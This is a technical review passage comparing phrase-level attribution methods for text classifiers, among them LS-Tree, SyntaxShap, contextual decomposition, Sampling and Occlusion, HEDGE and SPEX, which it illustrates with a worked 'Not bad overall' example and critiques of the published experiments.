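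Chen and Jordan tested the effect of context on the word "while" with three Yelp reviews. In one it introduces a contrast ("while the place has a great reputation"), in another it means "during the time that", and in the third it is part of "for a while". In BERT, the node above "while" scored 2.17 times the average for the contrast, 0.06 times for the second meaning and 0.08 times for the third. Chen and Jordan report that the node scored above average only for the contrast in all three networks, but by their own figures it also scored 1.76 times the average in the LSTM when "while" meant "during the time that". Three reviews are too few to establish a pattern.

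The last experiment concerns overfitting, which occurs when a classifier learns accidental features of its training texts. The interaction scores of overfitted networks varied more within test texts than within training texts. A statistical test on 300 texts from each set gave p-values below 0.05 when overfitting began, and Chen and Jordan propose using this result to decide when to stop training, which would require no labelled test data. The threshold depends on the number of texts, since a large enough sample would make a trivial difference significant. The variances could also differ without overfitting if the test texts differ in style from the training texts.

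### What phrases run alone can miss

Running the classifier on a phrase alone is a good way to find out how the phrase's words combine. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses a negative film review whose sentiment depends on the phrase "very little positive". Several attribution methods highlight "positive" but may miss "very little", which reverses it. If the three words form a node, LS-Tree measures them together, and the node's value would show whether the classifier treats the phrase as negative.

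LS-Tree shows less clearly how the phrase affects the rest of the sentence. In the sarcastic review discussed earlier, the condition "if you have no taste" lowers the log-odds on its own but raises them slightly after the praise. LS-Tree directly measures only the first effect. The top node's surplus of 2.67 shows that the two parts interact, but not whether the praise cancelled the condition or the condition changed the reading of the praise. Jin and colleagues instead average a phrase's effect over many sampled contexts.

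Word combinations that are not nodes in the tree do not affect the scores. If a second classifier gave "bad overall" a value of +3 instead of −3 but agreed with the first on all five nodes, LS-Tree would give both classifiers the same scores. This matters most when the parser is wrong, because "not bad" may then have no node, and LS-Tree would never run the classifier on that phrase.

Many of the inputs are also unlike anything in ordinary training data. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) trained a program to tell altered texts from intact ones. The program was much less accurate when a sentence was missing than when words were, and for most language models it was close to guessing. LS-Tree removes far more text than that experiment did, and more than half of its inputs are single words surrounded by padding. All nodes count equally, so the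 least natural inputs have the most influence on the fit. Training on masked texts would help. Giving larger phrases more weight would also help, but it would change the theorem's result.

### SyntaxShap and dependency trees

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) also uses grammar to limit the coalitions, but it keeps the Shapley idea of adding a word to other words. It explains why a language model generates a particular next word, and it uses a dependency tree, whose root is usually the main verb.

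The depth of a word in this tree determines the coalitions it can join. An allowed coalition contains every word down to some level and any selection of words from the next level, but nothing deeper. A word's score is the plain average of the changes it makes when it joins the allowed coalitions at its own level and above. If "bad" is the root of "Not bad overall", with "not" and "overall" below it, the calculation is:

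| Word | Coalitions it joins | Changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | the empty text | −3 | −3.00 |
| not | the empty text; bad; bad overall | −1, +5, +6 | 3.33 |
| overall | the empty text; bad; not bad | 0, 0, +1 | 0.33 |

This is the most intuitive explanation of the review so far, with "bad" negative and "not" strongly positive. But "bad" scores −3 only because it is the root, which can only be added to the empty text. Its score would be the same however many other words interacted with it.

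The scores sum to 0.67, not 3, because SyntaxShap omits some coalitions and weights the rest equally. Amara and colleagues instead attribute the loss of efficiency to language models, whose output doesn't always rise when words are added. That can't be the reason, because the values in the running example also rise and fall, and the Shapley values still sum to 3. A variant, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level, on the assumption that words near the root matter more. Its scores are −3, 1.67 and 0.17, which sum to −1.17 for a positive review. The assumption is questionable for sentiment, since an adjective well below the main verb often expresses the opinion.

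| Method | not | bad | overall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| Owen value | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Banzhaf value | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| LS-Tree | 1.38 | −0.63 | 1.13 | 1.88 |
| SyntaxShap | 3.33 | −3.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 1.67 | −3.00 | 0.17 | −1.17 |

The number of coalitions grows exponentially with the number of words on a level of the tree, so scoring a sentence with many words on one level takes a lot of computation. Amara and colleagues excluded sentences of more than 15 tokens for this reason.

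The SyntaxShap paper tested its method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by keeping the highest-scoring half of the words and measuring how much the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens changed. A smaller change is better. With Mistral, SyntaxShap got 0.499, 0.638 and 0.612 on three datasets, better than randomly assigned word scores, which got 0.574, 0.711 and 0.657. With GPT-2, it got 0.273, 0.350 and 0.357, worse than sampled Shapley values, which got 0.251, 0.283 and 0.284. Sampled Shapley values worked well with GPT-2 but did worse than random on all three datasets with Mistral. Something in the Mistral test may have gone wrong, so SyntaxShap's lead there is weak evidence.

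The researchers also examined 22 sentences where Mistral seemed to ignore a negation, such as continuing "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them, and the researchers interpret this as a mismatch between human and machine reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that "not" made "father" more likely, since "A father is a father" is an odd thing to write. The high score would then be correct.

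As defined, SyntaxShap scores each word separately and treats the pieces of a split word as separate nodes. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead describes it as scoring a phrase like "descending order" as a single unit. To get a phrase score, a user would have to add up word scores, which have no fixed total. Film reviews would raise further difficulties, because the method handles one sentence at a time and was tested only on sentences without punctuation.

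Excluding words by grammatical class risks missing some that affect the classifier's prediction. ConceptX, from *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025), samples coalitions of content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and does not score conjunctions. It could not assign a score to "but", although the interactions measured by LS-Tree at the nodes above that word were 1.5 to 3.4 times the average.

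## Separating a phrase's score from its surrounding words

LS-Tree runs the classifier on each phrase alone. Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, removes one phrase from the full text and records how much the output falls. Both methods measure how much a phrase matters, but they can give the same phrase scores with opposite signs.

| Phrase | Removed from the full text | Fed alone | Difference |
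|---|---|---|---|
| not | 3 − (−3) = +6 | −1 | 7 |
| bad | 3 − (−1) = +4 | −3 | 7 |
| overall | 3 − 2 = +1 | 0 | 1 |
| not bad | 3 − 0 = +3 | +2 | 1 |
| not bad overall | +3 | +3 | 0 |

Removing a phrase from the sentence and feeding the phrase to the classifier alone give scores that differ by the phrase's interaction with the rest of the sentence. The removal score includes all of this interaction, and the other score includes none. The choice of method hardly changes the score of "not bad", but it reverses the sign of the score of "bad".

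*Explaining by Removing* points out that each method relies on a single comparison. Shapley and Banzhaf values instead average many. A single comparison can be unrepresentative. For example, if a review contains both "superb" and "masterful", and either word is enough for a confident positive prediction, removing one changes little, so both score near zero.

Removal scores are also unsuitable for measuring how two parts combine. Running each phrase alone gives "not bad" a surplus of 6 over its parts, as calculated earlier. With removal scores, the surplus is 3 − 6 − 4 = −7. The scores of "not" and "bad" each include their interaction, so taking away both scores subtracts it twice. For any two phrases, the surplus from removal scores is the negative of their interaction in the presence of the other words.

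### Contextual decomposition

Both methods give the classifier altered text. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, which works on the complete sentence instead. It follows a phrase's contribution through the network's internal calculations, and each phrase takes about as much computation as one ordinary run.

The method was designed for LSTMs. At each word, an LSTM updates its internal memory and uses it to compute a list of numbers called the hidden state. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control how much old memory to keep, how much new information to store and how much of the memory to pass to the hidden state. The hidden state after the last word determines the prediction.

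Contextual decomposition splits every hidden state into two parts, h = β + γ. The part β comes from the chosen phrase alone, and γ comes from everything that involves other words. It splits the memory in the same way. The calculation has four steps, of which the first three repeat at every word:

1. Multiply β and γ by the network's weights separately. Add the current word's contribution to β if the word belongs to the phrase and to γ if it does not. Keep the bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input, as a third part ζ.
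2. Split the result of each activation function, the curve that the network applies to these sums, using the rule below.
3. When a gate multiplies another quantity, expand the product of the two sums. Products of β with β, or of β with a bias, stay in β. All others go to γ, including every product of the phrase with its context.
4. After the last word, apply the classifier's output weights to β. The result is the phrase's score. With two classes, the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative" is in log-odds.

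Jin and colleagues write the rule for an activation function σ as

β′ = ½ [ σ(β + γ + ζ) − σ(γ + ζ) ] + ½ [ σ(β + ζ) − σ(ζ) ].

The first bracket is the change from adding the phrase after the other words, and the second is the change from adding it before them. The rule averages these two changes, so for a single activation function it gives the phrase's Shapley value in a two-player game, where the players are the phrase and the rest. Applied to the whole classifier, the same average would give "bad" (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 and "not bad" (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Contextual decomposition may not give these scores, because it averages at each activation function separately and assigns the mixed products to γ. Its scores depend on the network's internal numbers, so they can't be calculated from a table of coalition values.

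The treatment of the bias is one of several conventions that affect the scores. The original method splits sums of up to four terms by averaging over the terms' orders, but it always puts the bias first because this improved the results. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that this inflates the bias's share and makes that share independent of the other terms. They average over all orders instead.

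Jumelet and colleagues also question the third step. Of the 15 products in an LSTM's memory update, the original method assigns only five to the phrase. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb's form depends on "boys", but the words in between affect when the network uses that information. Discarding all interactions with those words loses part of the effect of "boys". They therefore credit the phrase with products in which it supplies the information and the context only controls the gate. In "not bad", this would credit "bad" with the effect that "not" has on how strongly the network stores "bad".

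The two parts always add up to the hidden state, but the division between them can still be wrong. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies the way the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error.

### What the sentiment experiments showed

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on LSTMs trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and on Yelp reviews. One Yelp review contains the negative phrase "used to be my favorite". The four other methods they tried scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

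They also collected treebank reviews in which one third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. To measure how well each method separated positive from negative phrases, they used a statistic that runs from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a gradient-based method and 0.58 for leave-one-out.

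These experiments favour methods that ignore context because they treat the phrase's own sentiment as the correct answer. A negative score for "favorite" can be correct if it measures the word's effect in this review. "Used to be my favorite" implies disappointment, much of which may disappear without the last word. The experiments show that contextual decomposition recovers the sentiment of a phrase by itself better than the other methods do, but they don't show that the other methods misdescribe the classifier.

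To score negation, Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the negating word and the negated phrase from the score of the two together. The resulting scores clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out, the two groups overlapped around zero. Leave-one-out is at a disadvantage here because its surplus has the wrong sign, as the running example showed.

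### The two properties

Jin and colleagues ask what scores on a parse tree must be like if the surplus at each node is to show how its parts combine. They propose two properties:

- Non-additivity: a phrase's score is not simply the sum of its words' scores.
- Context independence: a phrase keeps the same score when the words around it change.

The first requirement, that a phrase's score differ from the sum of its words' scores, is too strong if taken literally. In a classifier that only adds up word weights, the sum is the right score, so the method need only allow the two to differ. The second requirement, that a phrase's score exclude the effects of surrounding words, follows from the definition of the surplus, which compares a combination's score with the separate scores of its parts. If the score of "bad" already includes an effect of "not", the comparison no longer isolates what the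 combination adds.

| Score for a phrase | Can differ from the sum of its words | Independent of context |
|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley or Owen values | No | No |
| Grouped Shapley value | Yes | No |
| Removal from the full text | Yes | No |
| Contextual decomposition | Yes | No |
| Phrase fed alone | Yes | Yes |

Contextual decomposition fails the second test because its rule for activation functions contains γ, the contribution of the other words. Suppose the activation function is tanh, the bias is zero and the phrase contributes β = 1. If the other words contribute nothing, the phrase's score is tanh(1) = 0.76. If they contribute γ = 2, the phrase adds only 0.03 when it is added after them, because tanh is almost flat there. It still adds 0.76 when it is added first, so its score is the average, ½(0.03 + 0.76) = 0.40. The phrase's score therefore falls by almost half when the surrounding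 words have strong sentiment of the same sign. The context also affects the score through the output gate, which depends on the other words and which Murdoch and colleagues did not split because doing so did not improve their results.

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) partly fixes this. It extends the method to other networks and uses the simpler rule β′ = σ(β), which ignores the other words. But it divides each bias between β and γ in proportion to their size. A phrase that contributes 1 gets half of the bias if the rest also contributes 1, but only a quarter if the rest contributes 3, so its score still depends on the context. Singh and colleagues adopted both changes after the earlier rules performed poorly on deep image classifiers, not to satisfy a stated requirement.

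*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to transformers such as BERT. In these models, each word draws information from others through attention, which scores pairs of words and converts the scores into weights. The new rule computes the attention scores for β, the phrase's share, from the phrase's parts alone. In the first layer, all other words then have scores of zero, but the conversion still gives them positive weights, so β depends on how many other words there are. Hsu and colleagues use the method to find circuits, the internal components that perform a task, and do not test it on sentiment phrases. On three standard tasks, it recovered circuits that people had identified by hand. It took seconds, while one earlier method often took hours.

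### Sampling and Occlusion

Feeding the classifier a phrase alone satisfies both properties exactly and takes one run, so a more complicated method needs justification. Jin and colleagues tested the risk of scoring text in isolation by training an LSTM on normal reviews and also on isolated words with reversed labels. It was as accurate on reviews as an ordinary LSTM, but its scores for isolated words were misleading because they described how the network handles words alone rather than in reviews. The scores had a correlation of −0.38 with the weights of a simple bag-of-words classifier.

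Their alternative, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), keeps the phrase in a full sentence but varies the sentence. A language model rewrites the words next to the phrase. The classifier then runs on the new text twice, once with the phrase and once with padding in its place. After K rewrites, the score is the average difference:

φ(p) = (1/K) × Σ [ s(x̂) − s(x̂ without p) ]

where x̂ is a rewritten sentence that contains the phrase p, and s is the classifier's score before its conversion to a probability. Jin and colleagues used 20 rewrites of the ten neighbouring words. The language model was an LSTM that they trained on the classifier's training texts.

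For "bad" in "Not bad overall", four invented rewrites might give these log-odds:

| Rewritten text | With "bad" | With padding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bad film | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| really bad acting | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| so bad throughout | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| not bad either | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Average | | | −2 |

"Bad" scores −2, which is closer to its score alone (−3) than to its score from removal (+4). If the same procedure gave "not" a score of −1 and "not bad" a score of +2, the phrase's surplus over its two words would be 2 − (−1) − (−2) = 5, and the reversal from negative words to a positive phrase would be visible on the tree.

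The last row of the table shows that the score also depends on how people use the word. The more often the training reviews negate "bad", the closer its score comes to zero, even if the classifier gives every sentence the same output as before. The score also varies by chance. With differences as spread out as these, 20 rewrites would give a standard error of about 0.7.

Using the training texts directly would make a language model unnecessary, but most long phrases never recur in them. Jin and colleagues tried this, and it worked well for single words but poorly for phrases.

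SOC is much slower than running the classifier on each phrase alone. Twenty rewrites require 40 runs of the classifier for each phrase, or about 1,500 for a 20-word sentence with a binary tree, compared with 40 for LS-Tree. SOC's scores are also only approximately independent of context, because words outside the ten-word window stay the same. In a long review, these words may include enough praise or criticism to make the phrase nearly irrelevant. For such cases, Jin and colleagues suggest computing a Shapley value within each rewritten text instead of removing the phrase.

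A layer-wise variant, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, applies the rewrites inside the network. It records the input h of each activation function for every rewritten text and sets β′ to the average of σ(h) − σ(h − β). This replaces the single actual context in the earlier rule with many sampled ones. The phrase's contribution is always added last, so the variant no longer averages two orders. It doesn't replace the phrase with padding, but it needs access to the network's internals, while SOC works with any classifier.

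### Why rewrite the context but pad the phrase?

Jin and colleagues also tried replacing the neighbouring words with padding. For BERT on the treebank, scores computed with padding agreed much less with human phrase ratings and the bag-of-words weights than scores from sampled contexts did. Agreement improved with more samples. It also improved with a wider window at first, then levelled off, which they attribute to words rarely interacting with distant ones.

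Replacing the phrase itself with sampled words did not help. For single words, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) likewise found no evidence in *Double Trouble* that the method of Kim and colleagues, which averages over BERT's guesses for a removed word, was better than deletion. One reason is that deleting a single word hardly reduces a classifier's accuracy, which leaves little room for improvement. Another is that BERT often guesses the removed word. It gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 before "stone", so "stepping" is compared mostly with itself and scores near zero. Its score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights.

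LIME fits a simple model to many copies of a text, with about half of the words missing on average. Filling the gaps with BERT's guesses did improve LIME's explanations in tests that retrained the classifier, but not in comparisons with human highlights. This supports SOC's combination of sampled neighbours and a padded phrase. Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell with sampled words, but this is less of a problem here because SOC replaces the context to remove its influence.

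A phrase's score can still depend on the surrounding words when the phrase makes them predictable. For example, the language model will usually generate "stone" after "stepping", so the score describes "stepping" in the context of "stone". For fixed expressions, it is better to score the whole expression.

### General behaviour and behaviour in one sentence

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that context independence makes the task a global explanation problem, meaning that the scores describe the classifier's average behaviour. That may not be what someone asking about a particular review wants.

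Scores should describe a classifier's general behaviour when the concern is a recurring pattern in its predictions. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) used SOC to show that a BERT hate-speech classifier treated words such as "Muslim" as evidence of hate in themselves. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty on the squared SOC scores of 25 words that name groups of people. The table gives averages over ten training runs. F1 measures how well the classifier finds hateful posts from the social network Gab. The last column is its accuracy on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the group words, which the researchers assumed to be free of hate speech.

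| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty on occlusion scores | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| Weak penalty on SOC scores | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Strong penalty on SOC scores | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The strong SOC penalty reduced false alarms about as much as the occlusion penalty, and its F1 was 2.6 points higher. This is probably because a low occlusion score requires the word to have no effect in that post, even in combination with the words around it, while a low SOC score only requires it to have no effect on average across contexts. The classifier can therefore still learn hateful combinations under the SOC penalty. The F1 gap is modest, since F1 varied by about 3 points between runs, but a second dataset showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

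Averaging a phrase's score over many contexts can mislead when the question is about a single disputed prediction. A reviewer who wants to know what would happen without "bad" in "Not bad overall" needs the removal score, which shows that the output would fall by 4. The average score of −2 suggests that it would rise. In the sarcastic review discussed earlier, the classifier's error appears only when "if you have no taste" follows "What a great movie!". Sampling other contexts would replace the words that produced the error.

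Jin and colleagues reply that scoring larger phrases higher in the tree restores the context. As phrases grow, less of the sentence is left to rewrite, and the score at the top is the output for the actual sentence minus the output for padding. In the running example, the scores of −2 for "bad", +2 for "not bad" and +3 for the review show both the word's usual effect and its reversal. This works well when the words that interact join low in the tree. If a word early in a long review changes the effect of one near the end, the interaction appears only at a high node, where it is hard to tell which words caused it.

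Removal scores can help to locate such cases and require one extra run per phrase. If "bad" has an SOC score of −2 and a removal score of +4, its effect in this sentence is very different from its usual one. One can then remove other phrases one at a time to find which removal makes the removal score of "bad" negative again. In this example, removing "not" changes it from +4 to −3, while removing "overall" only lowers it to +3.

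## Building the tree from the classifier instead of a parser

A parse tree shows which words belong together grammatically, but a classifier may combine them differently. In the review "a waste of good performance", the parse tree joins "good" to "performance" before adding "waste", so no node contains just "waste of good". If the classifier treats those three words as a unit, no score on the tree can isolate their effect.

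Some methods therefore build the tree from the classifier's outputs, so that words with strong interactions join near the bottom. They keep a tree because it limits how much the reader has to examine. A 20-word sentence contains 210 stretches of adjacent words, and a binary tree shows only 39. Singh and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer simple but informative explanations, and they use the tree to choose which phrases to show.

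### Merging words from the bottom up

Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), starts from the contextual decomposition scores described earlier:

1. Score every word separately and put the words in a ranked queue.
2. Take the highest-ranked item, along with any that rank almost as high, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these by one adjacent word. Rank each extension by its own score minus the score of the phrase it extends.
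4. Repeat until the tree covers the whole text.

The procedure works with any score for groups of words, including the value of each phrase alone. *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition* (Zhang and Nie, 2020) uses a simplified version that ranks by absolute size. On "Not bad overall", this version would select "bad" first, with a value of −3. Adding "not" changes the value by 5 and adding "overall" changes it by 0, so it would form "not bad" next, and the tree agrees with the grammar.

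Singh and colleagues call the difference in step 3 an interaction score, but it also includes the added word's own effect. The 5 above is the interaction of 6 plus the −1 that "not" scores by itself. A strongly emotional neighbouring word can therefore join a phrase early without interacting with it. Even a classifier that only adds up word weights would produce a tree that seems to show meaningful combinations. Subtracting the new word's own score as well would prevent this.

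Singh and colleagues use such a tree to explain why an LSTM wrongly labelled a negative review as positive. ACD found a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a long negative one saying that the cast can't "lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The total became positive only when the two phrases joined, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them. They may be right, but the total would also be positive if the two scores simply added up and the positive phrase had the larger score. Printing the interaction at the node where the phrases join would show which explanation is correct.

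### HEDGE: cutting at the weakest interaction

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) works in the opposite direction. Its method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts one span of adjacent words into two. At each step it considers every possible cut in every current span and makes the one that breaks the weakest interaction.

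"Not bad overall" has two possible first cuts. Cutting between "not" and "bad overall" breaks an interaction of 3 − (−1) − (−3) = 7, while cutting between "not bad" and "overall" breaks an interaction of only 3 − 2 − 0 = 1. HEDGE chooses the cut with the weaker interaction, so it divides the review into "not bad" and "overall", which matches the grammatical structure.

After the first cut, the strength of an interaction can depend on which other spans are present. HEDGE averages over them with the Shapley interaction index. If a and b are the two spans that a cut would create, and the text would then have k spans in total, the index is

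I(a, b) = Σ [ |S|! (k − |S| − 2)! / (k − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ a ∪ b) − v(S ∪ a) − v(S ∪ b) + v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other spans. The second bracket is the interaction of a and b when S is present. The first is the weight that S would have in an ordinary Shapley value if a and b were a single player.

For the remaining pair, "not" and "bad", the only other span is "overall". The interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6 without "overall" and 3 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 7 with it. Each case has a weight of one half, so the index is 6.5.

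The number of sets S doubles with every additional span. HEDGE therefore includes only m neighbouring spans in the calculation and pads everything else, on the assumption that words interact mostly with their neighbours. Chen and colleagues use m = 2. If this means one neighbour on each side, a candidate cut involves four spans and at most 16 coalitions, however long the review is.

The index only determines where to cut. Each span gets a separate score, which is the classifier's output for the predicted label on the span alone minus its highest output for any other label. Computing this score takes one run per span, and the result does not depend on the surrounding words. Unlike v, the score does not subtract the output for an empty text. If the classifier rates pure padding as slightly positive, every neutral word in a positive review will get a positive score.

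### What HEDGE finds, and what the sign of the interaction does

A classifier labels "a waste of good performance" negative, and the highest-scoring span in HEDGE's tree is "waste of good". The tree shows that "good" loses its positive effect inside a negative phrase. LIME, a word-level method, highlights only "waste", and contextual decomposition highlights "waste of", so neither shows what happened to "good".

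A second example compares two classifiers on a positive review containing "not a bad". BERT labels the review correctly, and HEDGE isolates "not a bad" as a unit at the first step. An LSTM labels the review as negative, and HEDGE's tree for it shows a negative "bad" but doesn't isolate the phrase. Comparing the two trees shows where the classifiers differ. A shared parse tree would also show this if its node for the negated phrase had different scores in the two models. "Not a bad" is not a constituent, though, because "a" and "bad" belong with the noun that follows.

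Chen and colleagues also tried merging spans upwards with the same interaction score and found that it worked less well. They argue that the estimates are least accurate at the bottom of the tree, because it has the most units, and that later merges inherit the errors. This is plausible given the neighbour restriction. When every unit is a single word, the classifier receives at most four words surrounded by padding, whereas the first cut from the top compares two large, intact pieces of the review and needs no approximation. Their evidence is one example, again "a waste of good performance", where merging upwards with an LSTM joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step. Cutting downwards is also risky, because two words separated by a wrong first cut stay apart at every level below it.

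The rule for choosing cuts has a more basic problem. HEDGE cuts first where the interaction is lowest, so it cuts at a strongly negative interaction before one close to zero. Negative interactions are common between words that make the same point. They also arise from saturation, because HEDGE calculates the index from probabilities. In the earlier example, the two words that each add 2 to the log-odds have an interaction of −0.28 on the probability scale, so HEDGE would separate them before separating either from a neutral neighbour with an interaction of 0.

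### Trees built from Shapley values

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, merge words upwards but measure interactions by absolute size. They define the interaction benefit of a phrase as its grouped Shapley value minus the Shapley values of its words, each calculated with the phrase's other words removed. For "not bad":

- The phrase as one player, alongside "overall", has a value of 2.5.
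- "Not" has a value of −1 when the only other player is "overall".
- "Bad" has a value of −3 when the only other player is "overall".

The benefit is 2.5 − (−1) − (−3) = 6.5, the same as the Shapley interaction index. For "bad overall" it is 0.5. With longer phrases, the benefit also includes the interactions inside each part, so the method subtracts those interactions to find what joining the two phrases adds.

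At each step, the method merges the adjacent pair whose interaction is largest relative to everything else involving the two units. Using absolute values throughout, it divides the pair's interaction by the sum of that interaction, the two units' interactions with their outer neighbours, and their Shapley values. The ratio is 6.5 / (6.5 + 0.5 + 2.33 + 0.33) = 0.67 for "not" and "bad", compared with 0.07 for "bad" and "overall".

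Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,048 artificial models they built from 11 yes-or-no inputs, so the true groups were known. Half of the models combined inputs with AND and then combined the results with OR, and the other half did the reverse. The table gives F1 scores for recovering the true groups.

| Method | AND groups | OR groups |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction benefits | 45.02 | 45.62 |
| HEDGE | 46.02 | 0.00 |
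| Pairwise SHAP interactions, absolute size | 29.77 | 29.74 |

No score could reach 100, because a binary tree contains nodes that don't match any of the true groups. HEDGE's score of zero follows from its rule for cutting. Two inputs joined by AND have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, but two joined by OR have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so HEDGE splits them first. In a review, "superb" and "masterful" behave like inputs joined by OR if either word is enough for a positive label. The last row shows that ignoring the interaction's sign is not enough by itself.

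Building the tree from the classifier takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues needed about 1,000 samples for stable Shapley values, and their estimates were less stable for BERT than for the other networks.

On real reviews, the trees usually formed clearly positive or negative phrases early. In one negative review, "inconsistent" was joined to "emotional", which changed "emotional" from positive to negative. A parser would normally attach "emotional" to its noun first.

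### Groups of words that are not adjacent

These trees contain only unbroken stretches of text. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that this restriction comes from human reading habits. Transformers such as BERT relate all the words of a text to each other in parallel, so distant words can interact strongly. In a review that finds "the band's courage in the face of official repression" inspiring, their method groups "courage" with "is inspiring" and leaves out the words in between.

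The method merges the two groups of words that most affect each other's attribution scores, whether or not they are adjacent. To measure this effect, it removes each group in turn, records how much the other's score changes, and adds the two changes. The scores can come from any attribution method. With leave-one-out, "bad" scores +4 in the full review and −3 without "not", a change of 7. The score of "not" also changes by 7 without "bad", so the pair's total is 14. The other two pairs, including the non-adjacent "not" and "overall", total 2 each.

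Without the restriction to adjacent pairs, a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words to compare instead of 19, and building the whole tree requires (20 − 1)² = 361 pair scores. With leave-one-out, each score needs only about one additional run of the classifier. LIME samples many altered texts for every score, and Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a very large amount of computation.

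Zhang and colleagues checked how often any non-adjacent pair had a stronger relative interaction than the adjacent pair they were about to merge. For BERT on SST-2, this happened in at most 3% of cases at each of the first five merges. For an LSTM, it happened in up to 19%. The argument from architecture would predict the opposite, since BERT relates words in parallel and the LSTM reads them in order. Ju and colleagues nevertheless report better results in deletion tests on BERT without the restriction to adjacent pairs. Both findings can be true, because the first check would miss a link between distant words that is useful but weaker than the adjacent one. SST-2 consists of single sentences, so neither result covers long reviews.

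Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *PE* mainly for speed. It places the words in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with room for branching structures because it expands rapidly away from its centre. It uses two trained projections of BERT's internal representations. The first puts texts with the same label near a common point. In the second, a word's distance from the centre reflects its depth in a dependency tree. The method gives each pair of words a weight based on their distance in the first space, their depths in the second and how much the output falls when both are removed. It then joins words in order of increasing weight, much as one would build the shortest road network connecting a set of towns.

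On Yelp reviews, building a tree took an average of 2.2 seconds per review, compared with 16.2 for the leave-one-out version of Ju and colleagues' method, 20.4 for the LIME version and 70.3 for HEDGE. These times exclude training the projections.

Chen, Li and colleagues trained the second projection on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences, so their tree is a compromise between the classifier and a parser. They describe their output term as a Shapley contribution, but it is a leave-one-out score, which does not measure the interaction of a pair. In the running example, removing "not" and "bad" lowers the output by 3, while removing "not" and "overall" lowers it by 6, because only "bad" is left. On this term alone, the method would join "not" to "overall" first. The other two terms may prevent this, but they describe the words' representations and not how the output responds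 to combinations.

### Finding interactions without a tree

More recent work drops the tree and looks for the strongest interactions directly. The difficulty is their number, since 100 words form about 79 million groups of up to five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking them all by assuming that only a few matter. They write the classifier's output as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

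where T runs over all groups of words, including the empty one. The coefficient F(T) is added if S contains an even number of the group's words and subtracted if it contains an odd number. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent.

The running example shows why few coefficients may be enough. The largest of its eight coefficients in magnitude are 1.625 for "not" and "bad" together and −1.125 for "not". The constant is −0.375, and the other five are all 0.125 or −0.125. The constant and the two largest coefficients reproduce 98% of the variance in the eight coalition values. Multiplying 1.625 by 4 gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all contexts equally and is again 6.5.

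SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, then recovers the large coefficients the way such a code recovers a message from a noisy signal. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the pair "never fails", whereas word-level methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores. It can handle texts of about 1,000 words, but needs around 20,000 runs of the classifier for a 100-word text.

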